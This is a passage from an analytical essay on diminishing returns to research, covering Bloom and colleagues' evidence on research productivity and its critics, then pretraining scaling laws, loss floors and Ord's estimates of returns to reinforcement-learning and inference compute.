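For crops, output is the growth in average yield per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, while the growth rate of corn yields declined, so research productivity fell 52-fold. When Bloom and colleagues included research on pesticides and herbicides, which had grown more slowly, the decline for corn was only 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose instead of falling.

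Medicine needed a different measure of output, because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted the new compounds that the US regulator approved each year. Approvals showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold. By 2007 the number of approvals per effective researcher had fallen to one eleventh of its 1970 level, but later recovered to about a fifth of that level.

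For individual diseases, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by falling death rates by the number of medical publications on the disease, or by publications on clinical trials alone. Each cancer trial publication was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, since researchers can divide the same work into more papers. The choice of publications also matters: for cancer as a whole, productivity fell by 0.6% a year when all publications were counted and by more than 5% when only trials were. But cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first and harder later, which matches the early part of Foster's S-curve.

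The company data cover publicly traded American firms since 1980 and measure output as a firm's average growth over a decade in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Across all samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. At that rate, firms would need 15 times as many researchers after three decades to achieve the same growth. Firms varied widely around this average. Of the 469 firms with sales data for three decades, 12% became more productive at research, and only 4% kept roughly the same research productivity.

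Sales growth is a much less direct measure of technical progress than transistor counts. Companies can grow through good marketing, and young firms tend to grow faster than old ones, so part of the measured decline may reflect firms getting older. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm shrank. When they put such firms back in with a growth rate of 1%, research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year, so the exclusion doesn't explain the decline.

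For the US economy, the measure of research output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the growth in effort, and less than a factor of two comes from slower growth in total factor productivity. To keep the same growth rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years.

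But a total for the whole economy could be misleading. If new products keep appearing and each has a research team of constant size, the total number of researchers rises even though every team is as productive as before. As an OECD chapter explains, it is therefore necessary to look at individual industries and firms, which is why Bloom and colleagues assembled so many separate cases.

Those cases don't rule out that improving existing products gets harder while inventing new kinds of product does not. This would require the number of people inventing new kinds to stay constant, which Bloom and colleagues consider unlikely in a growing population. In deep learning, the equivalent would be that pretraining becomes harder to improve while researchers find the next thing to scale as easily as ever, as in Ord's stack of S-curves.

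### The same pattern in China and Germany

*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the same method to Chinese and German companies, using detailed data over three decades. Research productivity declined in both countries. In a policy brief, Boeing and Hünermund infer that new ideas are universally harder to find.

Their replication makes it unlikely that the decline is peculiar to American firms or accounting. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because any flaw in using company growth to measure ideas would affect all three countries. Chinese firms also spent much of this period adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and growth from that source slows as a country catches up, even if inventing new things is no harder than before.

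### Why exponential growth as the baseline?

In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Bradford DeLong agreed that progress is getting harder by the measure Bloom and colleagues chose, which compares the number of researchers with percentage growth. He questioned that choice, asking, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Later doublings are far larger in absolute terms than earlier ones, so a researcher who contributes a smaller share of a doubling may still be adding more.

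For chips, measuring progress by transistors added instead of percentage growth reverses the result. Transistor counts rose about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. The number of transistors added to a chip each year per researcher therefore rose about 165,000-fold.

Measuring absolute gains instead of percentage growth makes little difference for crops. Corn yields have only about doubled, so a 52-fold fall in research productivity is still a fall of more than 20-fold in extra bushels per researcher. The US economy is similar. Total factor productivity, growing at 1.5% a year, has roughly tripled since the 1930s, which leaves a more than tenfold decline in research productivity in absolute terms. The medical results don't rely on the exponential baseline, since they count drugs and years of life.

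Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose their definition of an idea for convenience, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because economic models treat each idea as raising incomes by a certain percentage rather than a certain number of dollars. Their method is also useful in practice, because if users and investors expect chips to double every two years, the relevant cost is that of a doubling.

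DeLong's objection is therefore strong only for technologies that have improved by large factors. It applies to deep learning, as it does to chips, because time horizons have grown so much that the conclusion about diminishing returns can depend on whether we count hours or doublings.

### How much depends on the measures?

José Luis Ricón questions these measures on his blog, Nintil. He notes that Bloom and colleagues set aside the usual debate over whether progress has stagnated, assume that the familiar metrics are advancing as usual, and calculate how much it costs to keep them advancing. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the spending counted matches the research that affects the metric. For example, if a budget includes research that was never meant to raise crop yields, or leaves out a laboratory whose discovery did raise them, the estimate of research productivity will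 be wrong even when the figures for spending and yields are accurate.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tested several other measures of researchers' wages. College graduates' average earnings may understate the cost of a researcher of constant ability, because less talented people now attend college too. Adding 1% a year to wage growth reduced the estimated decline in research productivity to 5.8% a year for Moore's law and 4.1% for the whole economy. Using GDP per person instead of graduates' earnings gave 5.6% and 4.4%. The estimate of β for chips was 0.2 in both versions.

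They also replaced the physical measures of output with broader economic ones. With the extra 1% wage adjustment, research productivity fell by 4.6% a year when they used the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead of transistor counts. For agriculture as a whole, it fell by 2.7% a year relative to American research and 4.5% relative to research worldwide.

Another test in the 2017 paper allowed for researchers duplicating each other's work by setting λ to 0.75 instead of 1. This reduced the decline in research productivity for Moore's law from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. Productivity then rose in only two cases: cotton with crop protection, and cancer measured by publications.

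Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these findings alongside evidence from other papers. The "mostly" seems right, since research productivity falls by nearly every measure, though the size of the decline depends on the measure. For chips alone, estimates of the increase in research effort range from eightfold to 26-fold, even excluding the extreme case of Intel. A value of β estimated from such data can distinguish chips from corn, but it is too uncertain for a precise forecast.

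### Ideas, patents and growth

Bloom and colleagues infer from a gap between research effort and growth that ideas are harder to find. But research could produce as many ideas as ever while something else prevents those ideas from raising growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth, using patents to measure ideas. They also object that the idea production function can fit any record if economists may choose a different β for each industry and period.

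One study matched patents to confidential US Census data on private businesses from 1977 to 2021. Its totals show the familiar gap, with R&D roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded firms alone, which Bloom and colleagues studied, that ratio ended lower than it began. Patenting has shifted toward companies outside manufacturing, and listed companies hold a smaller share of patents than they used to, so a sample of listed firms misses a growing part of American invention.

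Fort and colleagues next compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained nearly 5% more. Returns to R&D within a firm still diminish, since doubling it yields only about 40% more patents, but they diminish less than they used to. Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms' patenting had fallen for reasons unrelated to their own R&D budgets, and found a significant long-term decline in only two of 18 versions of the test.

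The second step, from patents to growth, has not weakened either. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth in sales per worker that patents, firm size and firm age don't account for did decline. It rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its level in the late 1970s.

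A breakdown of total sales shows the same thing. From 2007 to 2012, patenting firms' sales fell by 6%. Their new patents predicted a 2% rise, but falling employment and other common factors outweighed it. From 1977 to 2017, patents predicted just over a quarter of these firms' sales growth.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret and may patent others mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The results were similar. If patents had become steadily less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened, but it did not. The link is still a correlation, however, and a firm doing well for other reasons may patent more and sell more.

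The two studies also measure ideas differently. Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth. Fort and colleagues count patents, and they acknowledge that more patents per year need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents. If a firm obtains ten patents every year, its output of ideas is constant by their count, but its stock of patents grows by a smaller percentage each year. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which baseline to use, the question DeLong raised.

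Several explanations could reconcile steady invention with disappointing growth. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because very large companies can keep competitors away from new technology. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to R&D had risen sharply. They conclude that inventions must also have become obsolete sooner as rivalry between firms increased. Another possible explanation, proposed in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, is that ideas are getting harder to sell rather than harder to find.

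These explanations apply mainly to results that measure progress by sales or economic growth. A large company's market power can hold back its competitors' sales, but it does not change how many transistors fit on a chip. The chip record therefore avoids much of this criticism. It is also the closest parallel to deep learning, where researchers can measure the efficiency of methods directly. The β for chips is far lower than the economy's, and the doublings continued for more than four decades, but research effort grew 18-fold during that time.

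## Pretraining experiments: how loss falls as compute grows

In pretraining, researchers can hold methods fixed and measure what compute contributes by training the same type of model on the same text with different amounts of compute. Nobody could run a similar test of how much researchers contributed to chipmaking, because it would mean repeating four decades of work with half as many of them.

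### Running a scaling experiment

A researcher picks a model design and a body of text, then trains dozens or hundreds of models that differ in number of parameters, N (the adjustable weights), and number of training tokens, D. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The researcher records the loss at the end of each run.

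A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. To plot loss against compute alone, researchers keep only the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, a procedure that *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) sets out formally. They then fit a curve through these points and extend it to forecast the loss at compute budgets that nobody has used yet. Careful researchers also leave their largest runs out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts the loss of those runs.

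Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made this method standard. (Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Whenever a single factor limited performance, the loss followed a power law in that factor:

**L = (N_c/N)^0.076**

**L = (D_c/D)^0.095**

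**L = (C_c/C)^0.050**

N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and doubling the compute multiplies it by 0.97. These relationships are straight lines on logarithmic axes, and they showed no sign of bending over many orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss by comparison.

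The formulas include no minimum loss, so they imply that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, because text is partly unpredictable. They also noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale. They estimated that the amount of text needed for efficient training grew only slowly with compute. At about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss predicted for that much text. The two curves crossed at a loss of about 1.7, which they suggested might be roughly the unpredictability of language itself, though the compute at the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

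### What the Chinchilla study corrected

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each when compute grows tenfold. The finding came from training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, which turned out to be too little text.

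They checked this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The trend that Kaplan and colleagues had measured therefore depended partly on how well developers divided their compute between model size and training text.

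Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error on the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights. Developers usually reduce it over the course of training, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all runs, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a bigger cause. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song trained tiny models and left these parameters out of the count, the best model size grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they included them, the exponent was 0.49, close to Chinchilla's 0.50.

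Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

**L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28**

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and training text, the two penalties shrink at the same rate, and their sum is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents on N and D. With the unrounded values of 0.339 and 0.285, this power is −0.155.

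That is about three times Kaplan's exponent, but Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and Chinchilla's only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embedding parameters and fitted a curve without a floor. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with 0.057 in Kaplan's closest equivalent, so the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies roughly agree about how models behave.

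Newer work has confirmed the general form of the Chinchilla law while finding small errors in it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalyzes 245 of the original Chinchilla runs. A power law fitted to models with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 1.34%, and a formula that allows some curvature reduced the error to 0.79%. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits both Kaplan's formula and Chinchilla's to models with a fixed ratio of text to parameters and tests them on models with other ratios. Kaplan's formula was less accurate, with an average R² of 0.50 compared with 0.78 for Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two formulas into a hybrid that had about a third of Chinchilla's error on larger models in one big collection of runs, although it was barely better on the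 runs farthest from the fitted range.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't include the cost of using the model afterwards. Many companies now train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the Chinchilla curve predicts for its compute, even if returns to compute haven't changed.

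### Ord's million-fold argument

In the Forethought essay, Ord starts his case that scaling is inefficient from Kaplan's exponent. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, halving it takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as much compute, since (2²⁰)^0.05 = 2. In Kaplan's chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes ten years.

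Ord then defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, the data as about the eleventh, and the number of parameters as the thirteenth. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as some fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3. He adds that the Chinchilla results are, if anything, worse, because their curve isn't quite straight on logarithmic axes and the compute needed grows even faster than a power law would suggest.

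The millionfold increase in compute does halve the loss, but "twice as accurate" understates the improvement because loss is logarithmic. At a loss of 6, a model assigns the correct token a typical probability of e^(−6), or about 1 in 400. At a loss of 3, the probability is about 1 in 20, roughly twenty times higher. That is still a small gain relative to the increase in compute.

The floor is a more serious problem for the argument. If no model can get below a loss of 1.7, then no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3, and the twentieth power doesn't describe how loss falls with compute at the scale of current models.

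### The same curve with a floor

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a rounded version of the Chinchilla law that depends on compute alone:

**L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

As compute grows from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the first term falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the loss falls from 1.90 to 1.80.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
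|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.12 | 0.42 | – |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Increasing compute a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, lowers the total loss by only about 5%, but it removes about half of the remaining reducible loss, the part that a better model could eliminate. Halving the reducible loss exactly takes about 88 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)).

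A coin toss shows why these descriptions sound so different. Nobody can predict a fair coin with a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose one forecaster believes the coin is biased and has a loss of 0.79, while another believes it is less biased and has a loss of 0.74. The second forecaster has half the avoidable error but a total loss only 6% lower, because most of the loss comes from the coin's randomness.

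Ord's calculation measures how a model's overall error in predicting text responds to compute. This error falls very slowly as compute grows, and more slowly at today's scale than his exponent suggests. On the curve with a floor, total loss falls roughly as compute to the power 0.05 at around 10²⁰ FLOP, near the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but only as the power 0.017 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord is right that Chinchilla makes this measure look worse. The factor of 88, by contrast, measures how fast a model closes the gap to a perfect predictor of the same text.

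The gap between a model's loss and a perfect predictor's loss is a better measure of whether pretraining is nearly exhausted than the loss itself. Kaplan and colleagues argued in 2020 that this gap, the distance from the noise floor, would be more meaningful because appending random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse. They thought that even a small decrease in the gap might significantly improve quality.

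Returns to compute diminish in absolute terms but not as a share of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor. A doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.021 at 10²⁴ FLOP and by 0.010 at 10²⁶, but every doubling removes about 10% of the reducible loss.

These steady returns still require compute to grow as about the 6.5th power of the improvement, far below Ord's twentieth power but more than twice the exponent he considers normal for tractable problems. If compute grows fourfold a year, each halving of the reducible loss takes 3.2 years. The roughly seventyfold increases in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would each have removed nearly half of the reducible loss if all three models had been on the Chinchilla curve. That fits Ord's remark that each jump brought a very perceptible improvement. Another two such jumps would take about 5,000 times the compute.

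The figure of 88 is far below the 60,000 in Lu's illustration because Lu combined a floor with an exponent close to those researchers get when they leave the floor out. His derivation of the exponent from α and β gives 0.155 with Chinchilla's numbers.

### How well do researchers know the floor?

Any measurement of loss relative to its floor, the level it approaches as compute grows, depends on where that floor is. No experiment has come close enough to the floor to observe it, so researchers infer it from how the loss curve bends.

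Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They estimated the irreducible loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The original fit was inaccurate because the fitting software had stopped too early, as a lead author of the Chinchilla paper later confirmed. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

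The correction raises the exponent for compute from 0.155 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 88. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.96, 3% above the original, but a reducible loss of 0.14 instead of 0.20, about 30% lower. A formula can therefore predict total loss well and still be badly wrong about how much further loss can fall.

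A forecast of total loss can be accurate to within a few percent and still have an error larger than the gain from doubling compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a doubling lowers total loss by only about 1%, while the power law in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* has an error of 1.34%. Errors are larger when the fit relies on very small models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%.

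The forecasts also reach far beyond the experiments. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed compute budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 30,000 times that. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast less certain with every further order of magnitude, and that estimating the floor adds more uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curvature in their results, so small and large models gave different projections. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

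The floor also varies with the data. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), the irreducible loss depends on both the training text and the test text. Program code could have a different floor from news articles, and a company can move the floor for the tests it cares about by improving its training data. Outside language, experiments may not detect a floor at all. *Predict before you train* (2026), a scaling study of models for particle physics, fits the Chinchilla formula to 136 runs and can establish only that the floor lies below about 0.2.

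The formula also assumes that the supply of fresh text grows with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with one trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 292 trillion. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) models training when developers have to reuse text. The loss then approaches the floor only if the amount of distinct text grows fast enough relative to the size of the model. Otherwise the loss levels off above the floor, and a shortage of data could be mistaken for a limit of the method.

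### What a small fall in loss is worth

The value of lowering a language model's loss from 1.90 to 1.80 depends on how much better the model becomes at useful work. Within one type of training, loss and task performance seem closely linked. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares models trained many times on the same text with models trained on paraphrases of it. Models with the same loss performed equally well on other tasks, regardless of which method was used.

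Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a simple account of how loss turns into test scores. Suppose an answer consists of T tokens that all have to be right, and the model's reducible loss on each is R. If the tokens are independent and the irreducible loss is negligible, the probability of a correct answer is

**accuracy = e^(−R·T)**

When R·T is 0.2, accuracy is 82%. Halving the reducible loss raises it to 90%, a second halving raises it to 95%, and a third raises it to 98%. Each halving multiplies the compute required by about 88. The error rate falls by roughly half each time, but the gain in percentage points shrinks.

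Real answers violate these assumptions because tokens aren't independent and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake. Average loss on web text may also be a poor predictor of loss on the few tokens that decide a mathematics problem. The example still shows how a model can improve steadily while its gains on a test shrink. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same contrast using the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, which has no upper limit. If a task consists of many steps, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the time horizon.

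Gundlach and colleagues had earlier used the shrinking gains in loss to argue that companies spending exponentially more will eventually have little advantage over those on a fixed budget, because every developer approaches the same floor. Fogelson and colleagues, whose team includes all three of those researchers, show that this conclusion holds for any score with a maximum but can fail for measures without one. Gundlach and colleagues had also limited their argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning changes what a model learns from, so the floor for human text needn't constrain models trained that way.

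### The "scaling wall"

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, claims that the return per tenfold increase in compute is already collapsing. As evidence, he drew an S-shaped curve of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against the logarithm of training compute. He anchored the curve to two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1, which he estimates used about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP respectively.

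The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a rough stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. It approaches a ceiling near 95%, and getting from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute is about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶, and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to general intelligence.

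Two anchors are too few to determine the ceiling, because many different S-shaped curves pass through any two points, with ceilings at 95%, 99% or 100%. Shukla tried several other families of curve and found that they converged at high compute, but the ones he names all level off by design. His numbers also conflict. If the gain starts at 12 points per tenfold increase and shrinks by a factor of 3.6 each time, as he reports, the score would eventually rise from 90% to about 99%, well above his ceiling.

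Shukla also uses the wrong exponent. He takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the rate at which loss falls with compute, but in their formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is 0.155, which is outside his uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. Under Fogelson and colleagues' model with the correct exponent, the gains near the top of a test shrink by a factor of about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, not 3.6, so progress is slow but continues.

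A larger and more careful study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026), supports the S-shape but not the general conclusion that returns are already falling. It analysed thousands of open-weight models and estimated the score that the best 2% reach at each level of pretraining compute. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute described this boundary well on all six benchmarks. On such a curve, the return per doubling of compute first rises and then falls, so whether returns are already falling on a benchmark depends on how hard it is for current models.

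The boundary for MMLU-Pro also barely moved between model generations, while the boundary for difficult mathematics kept rising at the same pretraining compute. Shukla's MMLU-Pro curve can't be applied to AI in general, because developers had found few ways to improve on that test other than using more compute.

On any test capped at 100%, gains in percentage points would shrink near the top even if models were improving faster than ever. In Shukla's projection, going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute. That would halve the error rate with far less compute than the 88-fold increase in the Chinchilla law. A ceiling below 100% could also come from errors in the test rather than a limit in the models. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%.

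Stronger evidence of exhaustion would be a rise in the compute needed to halve the error rate on a test with reliable answers and scores still well below the maximum. The experiments on pretraining loss haven't clearly shown such a rise, although forecast errors of 1% could hide one.

Forecasts from capped tests can also fail because people find new ways to use the models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported one such forecast for AI-written computer programs. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, a billion-dollar model would reach only 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. By the time CSET published this forecast, users had already exceeded it with existing models.

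## Experiments on reinforcement learning, thinking time and long tasks

After 2024, developers greatly increased two inputs besides pretraining compute: reinforcement-learning (RL) compute and inference compute. OpenAI began this shift in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, includes two charts of accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. One of these is the straight-line chart mentioned earlier. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes with the numbers removed.

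### How to read a straight line on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications. A straight line therefore means

**accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ C**

where C is compute and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. In OpenAI's inference chart, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% as compute grows a hundredfold, so b is about 30. If reaching 20% takes one unit of compute, reaching 50% takes ten units and reaching 80% takes a hundred. The first 30 points cost 9 extra units and the next 30 cost 90. Each doubling still adds the same 9 points.

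Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), another of Ord's essays, contrasts this with the usual chart of Moore's law, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line on that chart makes exponential progress look steady, while a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis makes exponentially rising costs look steady.

The essay also compares o1 with brute force. Large Language Monkeys ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The line for those results also looked nearly straight between 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the shape of o1's line is not evidence that it does.

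Brute force produces such a line because a test mixes easy and hard questions. If a model has a small chance p of solving a question on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a single question, this chance rises from 20% to 80% with only about seven times as many attempts. But if the difficulties of the test's questions are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly the same number of new questions within reach. The slope therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so it is safest to compare slopes on the same test.

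Better methods can shift the line to the left, make it steeper or raise the level at which it flattens. Forethought considers a shift the least impressive of these, since costs still rise exponentially. To tell these apart, we need to compare models at the same level of compute. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, compared with 32% for o1, but the most expensive version of o3 used over a thousand times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for that benchmark.

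### Ord's comparison of the two slopes

OpenAI's two o1 charts use the same test, and each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute, so Ord compared their slopes. Over that range, RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from inference compute. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases in RL compute (10,000 times as much), compared with two for inference compute (100 times as much).

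A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. Combining the training of o1 and o3, it shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. Ord also found that o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, improved on o1 by about as much as tripling o1's reasoning tokens would have. He found the same for GPT-5 compared with o3, but had to assume that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, so that case adds little evidence.

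The inference slope has broader support than Ord's RL slope, which comes from one company's training curves on one kind of test. Ord found a similar climb in Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI. In a separate analysis, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens it wrote, and again found a straight line on a logarithmic axis. He concludes that RL helps mostly by enabling models to use much longer reasoning.

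Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly one GPT generation, helps as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By his ratio, in which RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, that equals a millionfold increase in RL compute. This figure is very sensitive to the ratio. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the increase would be about 32,000-fold.

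RL was still good value at first because companies had spent so little on it. On Ord's slope, accuracy rises by about 15 points with each row of the table.

| RL compute as a multiple of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | 9% |
| from 0.1 to 1 | 82% |
| from 1 to 10 | 450% |
| from 10 to 100 | 818% |

Each doubling of RL compute brings the same return, but the return per doubling of the whole training budget falls steeply until RL makes up most of it. In October 2025, Ord judged that companies were approaching the third row and that cheap gains from RL were nearly over. In the February 2026 discussion (Tremlett and Ord), he estimated that companies could still increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and could afford another tenfold increase after that.

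### Objections in the February 2026 discussion

The millionfold figure applies to a company that scales up RL alone, which Ord doesn't expect anyone to do. In Tremlett and Ord, he says that it is mathematically better to divide compute in proportion to the gain per doubling from each use, and gives 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference as an example.

The rule follows from logarithmic returns. Suppose the score is b₁·ln C₁ + b₂·ln C₂ + b₃·ln C₃, and the three amounts of compute must add up to a fixed budget. The score is highest when one more unit of compute would add the same amount to any of the three terms, so b₁/C₁ = b₂/C₂ = b₃/C₃. When the company doubles its whole budget, all three terms grow, and with Ord's example ratio the total gain is six times the gain from doubling RL compute alone. A weak return to RL therefore means that RL should get a small share of the budget, but it doesn't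 show that growing the whole budget is futile.

Ben West, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, raised a different objection in the discussion. Costs may rise exponentially, but so may the value of the results. He pointed to OpenAI's charts, which showed its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. West found it implausibly simple to assume that a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, which would mean its value could not offset a more than twofold rise in compute costs.

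Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the revenue, and thought it more likely that growing revenue had let OpenAI buy more compute. He also found the match suspiciously close, since revenue depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers as well as on the quality of the models. His reply weakens OpenAI's evidence, but West's question remains open because test scores don't measure how much a better answer is worth.

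West also asked whether Ord's argument implied that compute would matter half as much in the next generation, a quarter as much in the one after, and so on. Ord said he meant more loosely that scaling had been a big deal and would perhaps be half as big a deal in future. He added that RL works well only on tasks where software can check the answer and that companies care enough about to train on, so benchmark gains may overstate progress on other tasks.

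### What larger experiments on reinforcement learning found

Ord had to read slopes off charts without numbers. Researchers have since run RL experiments with known amounts of compute. Their results revise his account by showing that the line eventually bends and that its slope and ceiling depend on the model and the method.

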